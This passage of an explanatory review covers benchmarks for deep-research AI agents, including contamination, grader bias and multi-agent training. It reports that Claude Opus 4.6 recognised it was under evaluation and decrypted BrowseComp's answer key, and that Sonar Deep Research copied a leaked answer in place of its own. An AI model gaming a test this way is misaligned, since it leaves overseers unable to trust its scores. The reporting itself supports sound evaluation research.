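OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions written by people, in April 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how the writers started with a person, place or thing, chose properties that together should fit nothing else, and asked what had all of them. One question is about a short-lived 1990s TV series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father worked in law enforcement for more than 30 years. Checking a suggested series is easy with a cast list, but each clue alone fits many actors.

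The question writers made sure that another person couldn't answer any of the questions within ten minutes, and that neither ChatGPT nor an early version of OpenAI's deep research could answer them. OpenAI reported that people gave up on about 70% of the questions after two hours of searching. Removing the questions that OpenAI's early models could answer probably made the test a little harder for those models than for anyone else's.

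GAIA's assistant tasks come in three levels of difficulty. Some involve reading images as well as browsing, so a model can fail for reasons unrelated to search.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions from more than 100 subjects, some multiple-choice and some short-answer. It is meant to test knowledge and reasoning, and many of the questions need no search. Companies report scores with and without tools.

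DeepSearchQA, which Google released with its December 2025 agent, requires complete lists as answers. Haas and Basu Mallick describe 900 handwritten tasks in 17 fields, in which each step depends on the one before. The test measures both precision (the share of the agent's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that the agent found). Suppose the bus manager asks which Minnesota school districts already run electric buses, and the correct list has ten districts. An agent that names eight, six of them correctly, has a precision of 75% and a recall of 60%. Naming every district in the state would raise recall to 100% but greatly reduce precision. The agent also has to decide when its list is complete, which it can rarely confirm from a single page.

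### Scores since February 2025

OpenAI reported that its first deep-research model scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and 67.4% on GAIA, where the previous best was 63.6%. On GAIA's hardest level it scored 47.6%. When it attempted each question 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, the overall GAIA score rose to 72.6%.

BrowseComp was much harder at first. Most of the OpenAI systems tested for its release scored below 10%, and the best reached about 50% with a lot of extra computation. In August 2025, Allabadi and colleagues published a test of one system from Anthropic and one from Google on 60 of the questions, and neither system answered any correctly.

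The table shows how quickly that changed. The figures come from the companies' own tests. The Decoder reported the ones for GPT-5.4, R&D World (2026) reported the ones for Claude Mythos 5, and the September figures are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Published | System | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research (a version of o3) | 26.6% | – |
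| December 2025 | Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 3 Pro) | 46.4% | 59.2% |
| By April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | – | 82.7% |
| By April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | – | 89.3% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 64.5% | 88.0% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, several agents together | – | 93.3% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 91.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% | 90.8% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | – |

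The first two rows are for deep-research modes. The others are for general models with search tools, which may not be the models used in the companies' research products. Google's agent also scored 66.1% on DeepSearchQA in December 2025. Deep Research Max followed in April 2026, and Haas and Tadepalli describe a "leap in performance" for it on search and reasoning tests.

The top scores on BrowseComp are now close to the highest achievable. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.7 points, or about nine questions, which could easily be due to chance. A perfect score may not be possible, because the question writers worked backwards from an answer and couldn't be certain that no other answer fit the clues.

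Humanity's Last Exam still distinguishes between the best models, but the highest achievable score is also unclear, since other researchers had to produce a corrected version. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on a variant called HLE-Diamond. The big companies have mostly stopped including GAIA in their announcements, and OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra don't include it.

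### Why published comparisons mislead

In OpenAI's February 2025 table, deep research scored 26.6%, compared with 9.1% for o1 and 13.0% for o3-mini. According to a footnote, however, deep research had a browser and Python, and the other models had neither. Three of the other models also answered only the questions without images. The table therefore can't show how much of the gain came from training the model to do research and how much from letting it look things up.

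Tools alone can raise a model's score substantially. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites xAI's Grok 4, whose score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 25.4% to 38.6% when it could use the web. Tools made less difference for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which scored 59.0% without them and 64.5% with them, according to R&D World. Most of its score therefore reflects what it already knew or could work out, and the exam has become a poor measure of search.

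Companies also choose which rival models to test and at what settings. For its April 2026 launch, Google compared its new agents with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. As The Decoder pointed out, GPT-5.4 wasn't the model in OpenAI's deep-research mode, and Google seems to have left out the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro. Google's BrowseComp figure for Opus 4.6 was also lower than the 84% that Anthropic reported. Google ran the model at a high reasoning setting, while Anthropic turned reasoning off because the model did better without it, so both figures may be correct for the settings used.

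OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra are the highest the model reached at any reasoning setting, so a user who picks one setting in advance might well get worse results. OpenAI also says that it tested its models in a research environment or through its API, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different results.

Tests also differ in how many tool calls, attempts and agents they allow, and raising any of these limits can raise a score. Letting several agents work together added more than five points to Mythos 5's BrowseComp score, which is more than the gap between most of the leading models. A score reported without these limits is hard to compare with any other.

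### Leaked answers

A search agent can sometimes find a test's answers online, because researchers publish test sets and copies spread to other websites. OpenAI found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely, so it blocked several websites and URLs before testing its deep-research model. It didn't say how much the leaks would have raised the score.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests, measured this effect in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). In May and June 2025, they ran three Perplexity models on Humanity's Last Exam and checked whether the search results included copies of the exam on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Each model retrieved a copy with the answer for about 3.4% of the questions. In one case, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research worked out its own answer, found a different one in the leaked copy and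 submitted that instead.

Leaked questions might also be easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran the same questions again. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. That lowers the score on the whole exam by half a point at most, but other sites also have copies. Scores also fell when the researchers allowed only pages from before the exam's release, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research. Some of the newer pages may have contained leaked answers, though others may simply have been useful.

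Older tests can leak far more. Wang and colleagues tested agents on medical question sets, which exam-preparation sites copy freely. Tongyi DeepResearch found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA but only about 3% of those in MedQA. Gemini Deep Research, however, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions sampled. Leakage seems to depend heavily on the agent and its search engine, as well as on the test.

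Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They appear to have compared Tongyi DeepResearch's score on all the questions (24.8%) with its score on the 77 for which no test-related websites turned up in the search results (20.8%). The estimate is shaky because those 77 questions may have been harder, and because the agent found an explicit answer for only three of the 149.

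OpenAI published BrowseComp's answers in encrypted form, which makes them harder to find by accident. But according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 inferred during the test that it was being evaluated, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. Anthropic disclosed this in March 2026.

The effect on the published scores was small. Anthropic improved its checks and found 11 questions that a group of Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, and their score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such cases for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still got five right, and lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%. However, Anthropic's original checks had missed some cases, and outsiders can't tell how many similar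 ones other companies have missed.

### Answers the model already knows

A model can use what it learned in training even when websites are blocked. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, agents often use the web to confirm answers they already have.

LiveBrowseComp reduces the role of memory by using 335 handwritten questions that depend on facts published in the 90 days before the researchers built the test. Without search, every agent scored below 2%. With search, the agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and an agent's rank on BrowseComp did not reliably predict its rank on LiveBrowseComp.

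*EvoBrowseComp* (2026) takes a similar approach with 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. AI agents write the questions from recent web pages, so the researchers can cheaply replace questions that become too well known. In June 2026, the strongest models tested scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them.

Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the new questions could be harder in other ways and search engines may have indexed recent pages less thoroughly. But a BrowseComp score of 90% doesn't mean an agent will find nine out of ten obscure facts from last month.

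### Separating the search engine from the model

When an agent fails on the live web, the cause could be the model or the search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) made the cause easier to investigate by giving every agent the same fixed collection of 100,195 web pages.

To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it for pages supporting each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing evidence. The final set has 830 questions, with about six supporting pages each on average. The researchers also searched Google for parts of each question and added pages that look relevant but don't help. The test may be easier than BrowseComp because it leaves out questions for which o3 and the students couldn't find complete evidence.

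Chen and colleagues ran the same models with two search tools. BM25, a traditional method, ranks pages by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer one, ranks them by how closely their meaning matches the query's, which it measures numerically.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question with the newer tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 21.7 |
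| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Search-R1 (32 billion parameters) | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.7 |

A newer, better search tool raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and GPT-4.1's by about 21. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5 scored twice as high as GPT-4.1 with that same tool. GPT-5 also made more than twice as many searches, so better queries alone don't explain the difference.

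When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting pages instead of having it search for them, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Its low scores when it had to search therefore came mostly from failing to find the evidence, partly because each search showed only the first 512 tokens of five pages. Adding a tool for opening whole pages raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%.

The agents also had to state how confident they were in each answer. Chen and colleagues compared their stated confidence with how often they were right and calculated a calibration error, which is zero when the two match. With the newer search tool, the error was 9% for GPT-5 and 55% for GPT-4.1, so a user could take GPT-5's stated confidence fairly seriously on questions like these, but not GPT-4.1's.

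A collection of 100,000 pages is tiny compared with the web, which may exaggerate the value of the newer search tool. When Chen and colleagues expanded the collection to 9.8 million pages, the tool's advantage over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B, a weaker open model, though they concluded that their overall findings still held. They didn't repeat this test with GPT-5 or o3, so the effect of a larger collection on strong models is unknown.

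Researchers have since moved to larger collections. *CORE* (2026) describes tests that pair BrowseComp-Plus questions with 553 million documents from a web collection built independently of the questions. Another version has 232 questions that an agent can answer from about six million Wikipedia articles. An agent restricted to a fixed collection can't search the live web for a leaked answer key, but it may still have learned the answers in training.

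## Grading whole reports

Most people who use a deep-research mode want a report rather than one short answer. Tests of whole reports work much like the rubric-based training described earlier. An automated grader checks each report against weighted criteria.

### How DRACO scores a report

*DRACO*, a test by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues that Perplexity published in February 2026, started from 1,000 difficult requests that people had sent to the company's own deep-research mode in autumn 2025. A request counted as difficult if the user had reacted badly to the answer, for instance with a thumbs-down.

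A language model then removed personal details and made each request longer and more precise. One user had briefly asked about tax-efficient investing on an irregular freelance income. The finished task describes a 42-year-old graphic designer in Toronto with two children and an income of 95,000 Canadian dollars, and names the savings accounts to compare. Filtering and sampling left 100 tasks in ten areas, including finance, law, medicine and shopping. Precise tasks are easier to grade, but they don't test whether a product can interpret a vague request.

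Twenty-six experts, including medical professionals, lawyers and financial analysts, developed the rubrics. One expert drafted each rubric with the help of a language model, usually in 45 to 60 minutes, and a second reviewed it. The average task has 39 criteria. About half concern facts the report should state, and the rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and citation of primary sources. Roughly one criterion in ten describes a fault and has a negative weight. Penalties outside medicine typically range from −10 to −25, while the penalty for a dangerous medical recommendation can be −500.

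The main grader, Gemini 3 Pro, decides whether the report meets each criterion, with no half marks. The score uses the same formula as DR Tulu's training (the weights of all criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights), except that it can't fall below zero. An invented rubric for the bus manager's question might have four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the report meet it? | Points |
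|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the loss of range in winter | +20 | Yes | 20 |
| Estimates the cost of chargers | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Compares repair costs with diesel | +10 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a grant that has closed | −25 | Yes | −25 |

The report earns 5 of a possible 40 points, or 12.5%. Without the mistake about the grant, it would score 75%. Zhong and colleagues also calculate an unweighted pass rate, in which avoiding a fault counts as a pass. This report passes two of the four criteria, or 50%. The choice of weights can greatly change a single report's score, but both measures rank the seven systems in the published results in the same order.

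### DRACO's results

Zhong and colleagues had three different models grade the same reports. Their headline results are the ones from Gemini 3 Pro.

| System | Graded by Gemini 3 Pro | Graded by GPT-5.2 | Graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research on Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research on Claude Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 43.3% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 59.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% |
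| Gemini Deep Research (December 2025 version) | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI deep research (o3, June 2025 version) | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% |
| OpenAI deep research (o4-mini, June 2025 version) | 41.9% | 25.3% | 41.7% |

The winning system scored 90.3% for presentation but only 67.9% for factual accuracy and 64.6% for citations. That is an awkward combination for readers. As the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard* points out, polished writing makes errors harder for a non-specialist to notice. (One of DRACO's authors teaches at the school.)

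Perplexity wrote the test and its own product scored highest, which is a reason for suspicion, but parts of the design worked against the company. The tasks came from requests that its product had handled badly. If the product scored above 90% on a finished rubric, the task went back to the first expert for revision. About 45% of the tasks went back this way, while tasks on which only a rival's product did well stayed unchanged.

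Other choices favoured Perplexity. Zhong and colleagues tested OpenAI's product through its API, using models from June 2025, although ChatGPT switched to GPT-5.2 in the same month that DRACO came out. Claude's Research mode is missing because Anthropic doesn't offer it through an API, so the two Claude entries are ordinary models with tools. Perplexity's entry ran on its live service. Perplexity also says its product leads in all ten areas, but that claim uses the better score of its two versions in each area. The version running on Opus 4.6 beat every rival in eight areas. On searches for an obscure fact, it scored 58.1%, behind both Gemini (62.8%) and Opus 4.6 with plain tools (66.2%).

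The results are decent evidence that Perplexity's product was better than Google's at these tasks in early 2026. The 18-point lead over OpenAI is much weaker evidence, because it compares a new product with an old one.

The choice of grader changes the scores considerably. GPT-5.2 gave every system 15 to 24 points less than Gemini 3 Pro did. The top four systems kept their order with all three graders, but Perplexity's lead over Opus 4.6 with plain tools shrank from 10.7 points to 5.4 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the reports. The order changed further down the ranking, where OpenAI's o3 version was 5.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini as the grader and 9.3 points behind with Sonnet. Sonnet's scores may be biased toward Claude's writing style, since the two plain Claude models gained the most when Sonnet graded. GPT-5.2's scores showed no similar bias toward OpenAI's reports.

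Newer DRACO scores come from different graders. Steel.dev's *DRACO*, a leaderboard last updated in June 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4% in Anthropic's own test, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. The same model got 58.8% in a test by OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader. The settings may also have differed, so the grader may not explain the whole gap. The leaderboard's top score, 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5, also comes from Anthropic with an Anthropic grader, so comparing it with Perplexity's 70.5% would be a mistake.

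Companies still use DRACO. The system card for Claude Opus 5 covers four search tests, including BrowseComp and DRACO. Anthropic kept only Humanity's Last Exam and DRACO in the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### DeepResearch Bench

*DeepResearch Bench*, released in June 2025, was not written by any of the companies it ranks. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with about 96,000 real queries to a search chatbot, kept the roughly 44,000 that called for deep research, and sorted those by topic. Experienced specialists then wrote 100 tasks with a similar mix of topics, half in Chinese and half in English.

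Automated graders tend to give nearly every report a high mark when they read it alone. Du and colleagues therefore have the grader mark each report alongside a reference report on the same task. For each task the grader writes its own criteria and weights under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. The final score is

```
score = 100 × report's mark / (report's mark + reference's mark)
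```

A report as good as the reference scores 50. If the grader gives the report 6 and the reference 8, the report's final score is 43, so a gap of a few points can mean a fairly large difference in quality.

A separate measure covers citation support. The grader lists every statement that cites a web page and removes duplicates. Software then downloads each page, and a cheaper Gemini model decides whether the page supports the statement.

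| Product (published June 2025) | Report score | Cited statements with support | Supported statements per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |

Gemini's reports contained by far the most supported statements, but also the most unsupported ones. The averages imply roughly 25 unsupported statements per report, compared with 12 for OpenAI and 3 for Perplexity. Someone who wants many leads to follow up might still prefer Gemini, while someone who plans to copy figures into a budget might prefer Perplexity. These counts exclude statements without citations.

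DeepResearch Bench has its own fairness problem. Gemini's deep-research mode came first, but it also wrote the reference reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the grader. Du and colleagues chose that grader because it agreed with people slightly more often than three alternatives did. The reference reports are probably the bigger problem, because the grader scores every rival's report by comparing it with one that Gemini wrote. Gemini's lead of 1.9 points over OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that its reports are better, though the larger gap between those two and the other systems is more convincing.

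Perplexity came third here and first in its own test eight months later. Both results could be right, because the later test used versions of the product built on Claude models that didn't exist in June 2025.

### Judging reports against each other

Two reports can satisfy the same rubric and still differ in usefulness. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to assess Japan's market for elderly consumers up to 2050. One report estimates total demand and tests how far the estimate depends on its assumptions. The other divides older people into groups and describes what each might buy. Both could get full marks on a checklist, but a reader choosing between them wants to know which analysis helps more.

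CompareDR, from November 2026, uses two kinds of criteria to grade reports on 40 tasks taken from earlier tests. The grader, GPT-5.5, marks each report alone on 776 criteria, mainly on whether it does what was requested. On another 323, mostly about reasoning, synthesis and readability, it compares two reports and judges which is better and by how much. It compares each pair twice, once in each order, because graders sometimes favor whichever report comes first. A second model looks up claims that could change a verdict.

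| Product | Model | Total | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-6 | 83.1 | 86.1 | 74.8 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | LongCat | 82.6 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Kimi Researcher | Kimi K3 | 78.9 | 76.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Research | Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 52.0 |
| MiniMax Agent | MiniMax M3 | 64.5 | 60.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT Researcher | GPT-5.5 | 59.0 | 59.1 | 36.4 |
| DuMate Deep Research | Undisclosed | 56.1 | 50.2 | 35.1 |
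| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 51.2 | 46.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Qwen 3.8 Max | 38.5 | 39.6 | 16.1 |

The Gemini product that ranked low ran on a Flash model, part of Google's lighter line. The ranking may not hold for Deep Research Max, which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro.

LongCat's position needs more caution. Several of the people behind CompareDR work for Meituan, the Chinese company that makes LongCat, and some of them also worked on LongCat's research agent. In another set of reports, from seven systems, LongCat scored only 68.8, almost level with Claude. The two sets evidently contain different LongCat reports, because its mark for following the request, which doesn't depend on the other systems' reports, also rose. LongCat's rank also depends on the grader. On a subset of 20 tasks and four systems, DeepSeek's model ranked the systems in the same order as GPT-5.5, but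 Gemini 2.5 Pro moved LongCat above both OpenAI and Claude.

### Do automated graders agree with experts?

To check a grader, researchers usually show people two reports on the same task and count how often the grader picks the report they prefer. People also disagree with each other, so this rate should be compared with how often two people agree. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, collected such figures for several tests, including ResearchQA and OpenScholar. They also checked in detail ScholarQA-CS2, which their own institute, the Allen Institute for AI, made to test computer-science reports.

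| Test | Grader agrees with people | People agree with each other | Systems compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 71.3% | 68.4% | 4 |
| ResearchQA | 75% | 84% | 3 |
| OpenScholar | 50% | 68% | 3 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 51.6% | 55.0% | 6 |
| CompareDR | 86.3% | Only one reviewer | 7 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because agreement is higher when the systems differ clearly in quality and depends heavily on how the researchers treat ties. For ScholarQA-CS2, Hwang and colleagues counted cases where only one of the two experts called a tie as disagreements. Giving those cases half credit raises agreement between experts from 55.0% to 82.9%.

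A grader can agree with experts about as often as they agree with each other and still be wrong in cases where the experts agree. Hwang and colleagues found that the grader matched the experts on 62.4% of the pairs where both experts gave the same verdict.

Graders are better at ranking products than at judging one report, because errors on individual reports partly cancel out in an average over many tasks. In DeepResearch Bench, the grader's average scores for four products had a correlation of 0.995 with people's average scores. But a crude grader with a simple prompt reached 0.989 while agreeing with people on only 58.9% of individual pairs, so a high correlation is weak evidence of a good grader. A company can reasonably use such a test to choose between products whose scores are far apart, but the bus manager would learn little from having a model grade her one report.

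Experts' standards also vary. Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's overall preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another put much more weight on citations. The grader agreed with experts on 65.0% of 60 pairs when the questions were near their field, and on 57.3% of 75 pairs when the experts had written the questions about topics they knew intimately. With so few pairs, that difference could easily be chance. If it is real, graders judge more like a general researcher than a specialist.

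The grader and the experts agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported by its citations and 75% of the time on whether each citation was relevant to its claim. When they disagreed, the grader was usually more lenient. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also checks citations in DeepResearch Bench, so the support rates in that test may be somewhat too high.

CompareDR's figure of 86.3% means that the grader matched 69 of 80 preferences. The preferences all came from one reviewer on the project team, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. The grader missed all seven pairs that the reviewer called ties. Simply asking GPT-5.5 which report was better produced 67 matches, so the elaborate procedure added little on this measure.

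Agreement was lowest on the quality of evidence, at 58.8%. Looking up claims sometimes caught a fault. One Gemini report on removing alcohol from wine cited a study to support the operating temperatures it gave for one machine, but the study describes a different technology with different operating conditions. The grader lowered the report's mark once it had this information. But overall agreement was 69 of 80 with or without these checks.

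### What a rubric leaves out

Wu and colleagues also tested whether graders can detect when a report gets better or worse. They took 40 reports and made three edited versions of each: one better, one worse and one about equally good. The edits mostly changed the analysis and presentation, not the facts or coverage. When the grader scored each report separately, it detected only 6 of the 40 improvements and 14 of the 40 deteriorations. The full method, which adds direct comparisons, detected 32 improvements and 19 deteriorations, so it still missed about half of the reports that had become worse. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the cut-off for a tie using the same reports.

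A rubric also gives no credit for a correct point that nobody listed. Suppose a report includes the manufacturer's recall of the battery in the bus model the manager is considering. This could be the most useful sentence in the report, but it gets no points if the experts didn't know about the recall. Rubrics go out of date too. If a criterion requires last year's grant amount, a report that correctly gives this year's fails it.

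*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) criticizes DeepResearch Bench for grading only the finished report, which doesn't adequately show how well the agent searched and reasoned. A model could, for example, write much of a good report from memory.

The most serious gap in this kind of grading is probably that it can miss errors the criteria don't list. The average DRACO task has 20.1 criteria for facts a report should state and only 0.4 for false statements it should avoid. A report could include all the expected facts along with a dozen invented ones and lose few points, unless a more general criterion covered them. Finding those errors requires checking each claim in the report, which is why some outside testers check reports by hand.

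## How much comes from training, surrounding software and longer runs

A product's test score combines the effects of its model, the surrounding software and the length of its runs. Developers disagree about which of these matters most.

Three weeks after the launch, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led deep research at OpenAI, made the case for training in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin had previously worked at a startup that built agents in the usual way, where people wrote out a graph of steps and a language model made the decisions at some of them. This produced prototypes quickly but failed in real use, because the developers couldn't foresee every situation and nobody had trained the models to make those particular decisions. Tobin argued that reinforcement learning on whole tasks works much better because it optimises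 directly for the result.

Fulford added that research often means changing strategy because of something on a page, and doubted that any script could be as flexible as a trained model. For example, a script for the bus manager might have no step for finding another grant programme if one had closed.

Fulford and Tobin both conceded a good deal to the other side. Fulford recommended something like Tobin's graph for predictable workflows and said much of the product's analytical skill came from o3 itself. Tobin would use ordinary code to enforce firm rules, such as keeping a model out of a database.

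The opposing view is that a strong general model with good orchestration is enough. Anthropic's Research mode is the best-documented case of this approach. In Perplexity's own test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59.8% with plain tools and 70.5% inside Perplexity's system.

### Anthropic's team of agents

In the June 2025 version, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned the research and saved the plan outside its context window, in case the window overflowed. It then usually started three to five subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 that worked in parallel. Each received an objective, a format for its findings, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. For the bus manager, one might look into winter range, another into chargers and a third into repair records. Each subagent had its own context window and returned only a condensed result, so together they could read far more than would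 fit in one agent's window. A separate agent added the citations at the end.

The engineers fixed most problems by changing the prompts. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for a simple question, or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Human testers noticed that the agents selected content farms over academic PDFs, so the engineers added advice on judging sources.

On Anthropic's internal research test, the team of agents did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 working alone. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%. In one task, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly, one search at a time, and failed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes these results and writes that the company's account ended his scepticism about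 such systems.

The team also used far more computation. Anthropic reported that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) puts the team's use at 3.75 times the single agent's and attributes many of the gains from such teams to the extra tokens. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, token use explained 80% of the variation in BrowseComp scores, although switching to a newer model helped more than doubling the token budget. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from teamwork and how much from the larger budget. However, a single agent might not be able to make good use of so many tokens in one context window.

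*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with teams of agents under the same total step limit. On BrowseComp-Plus, teams whose agents worked independently did 35% worse than a single agent, and more structured teams did only modestly better than a single agent. On a set of financial tasks, every kind of team did 57% to 81% better than a single agent.

The structure of the questions probably explains much of this. Subagents can look up different companies' boards at the same time. But to find the minute of the winning goal in the 1976 FA Cup final from clues about a World Cup referee, an agent has to identify the referee first, so most subagents would have little to do if the search were split up.

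Anthropic has since become more cautious about teams of agents. Its *Building multi-agent systems* describes companies that spent months building elaborate teams, then found that better prompts for one agent worked just as well. It reports that teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic still recommends teams for searching large amounts of material, mainly because they are more thorough. They often take longer overall than a single agent, even though the subagents work in parallel.

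### Training the team together

Epoch AI predicted in August 2025 that models trained to coordinate would replace hand-written roles. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested this kind of training. Its method, LEAD-RL, trains one model to act as both the lead agent and the subagents.

The reward depends only on the team's final answer, so a subagent can be rewarded for misleading a team that succeeds anyway, or penalized for finding key evidence for a team that fails. A judge model therefore labels each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful. If one of four attempts succeeds, the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A helpful report in a failed attempt gets 0 instead of −0.58, and a harmful report in the successful attempt gets 0 instead of +1.73. Neutral reports keep the team's advantage.

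Wu and colleagues ran several models on BrowseComp with and without subagents, under the same budget:

| Model | Alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Ling-3-Flash, before this training | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Ling-3-Flash, after this training | 66.5% | 73.5% |

The three larger models gained 6 to 9 points from the team without any training for this system, which is good evidence that orchestration can improve results on its own. Ling-3-Flash, a smaller model, gained nothing from the team until it was trained for the system, which supports Fulford and Tobin's case for training.

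A second comparison shows which part of the training helped. The last column counts the lead agent's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each round, since the lead has to wait for that subagent to finish.

| Training of Ling-3-Flash | Accuracy | Steps on the longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.5% | 403 |
| Then reinforcement learning for the lead agent only | 70.4% | 422 |
| Then reinforcement learning with the same credit for all | 71.0% | 323 |
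| Then LEAD-RL | 73.5% | 244 |

Imitation accounts for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. LEAD-RL added one percentage point, about 13 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, which could be chance, and the simpler kinds of reinforcement learning seem to have lowered accuracy slightly. LEAD-RL's more impressive result is that it cut steps by 40% while keeping the higher accuracy, though the untrained model took only 251 steps, so the cut mostly reversed an increase that came with imitation.

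### Separating training from software

Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues (2025), in *SFR-DeepResearch*, trained single agents at Salesforce and, before training began, measured the effect of their software. They had noticed that two open models reasoned well at first but stopped early or repeated themselves once tool results began arriving as new conversation turns.

At each step, the new software puts the question and all earlier tool calls and results into a single message, leaving out the earlier reasoning. It also repairs badly formatted tool calls and lets the model condense its own history. The table includes results on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions.

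| Model and test | Usual format | New software | Then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, FRAMES | 58.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, FRAMES | 52.5% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 12.3% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, HLE | 8.8% | 9.9% | 13.2% |

The surrounding software improved FRAMES scores more than training did, while training contributed more on HLE. The software helped largely by avoiding these two models' weakness with long conversations, so the gain might be much smaller for a model that handles them well. The starting model also mattered. The Salesforce agent based on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, scored 28.7% on HLE, far above the agent based on the larger QwQ-32B.

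Reinforcement learning needs fresh searches throughout training. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether an agent needs this live practice. Their 8-billion-parameter model first imitated 33,000 example runs. It then learned from 21,000 pairs of its own earlier attempts through direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better attempt in each pair over the worse one.

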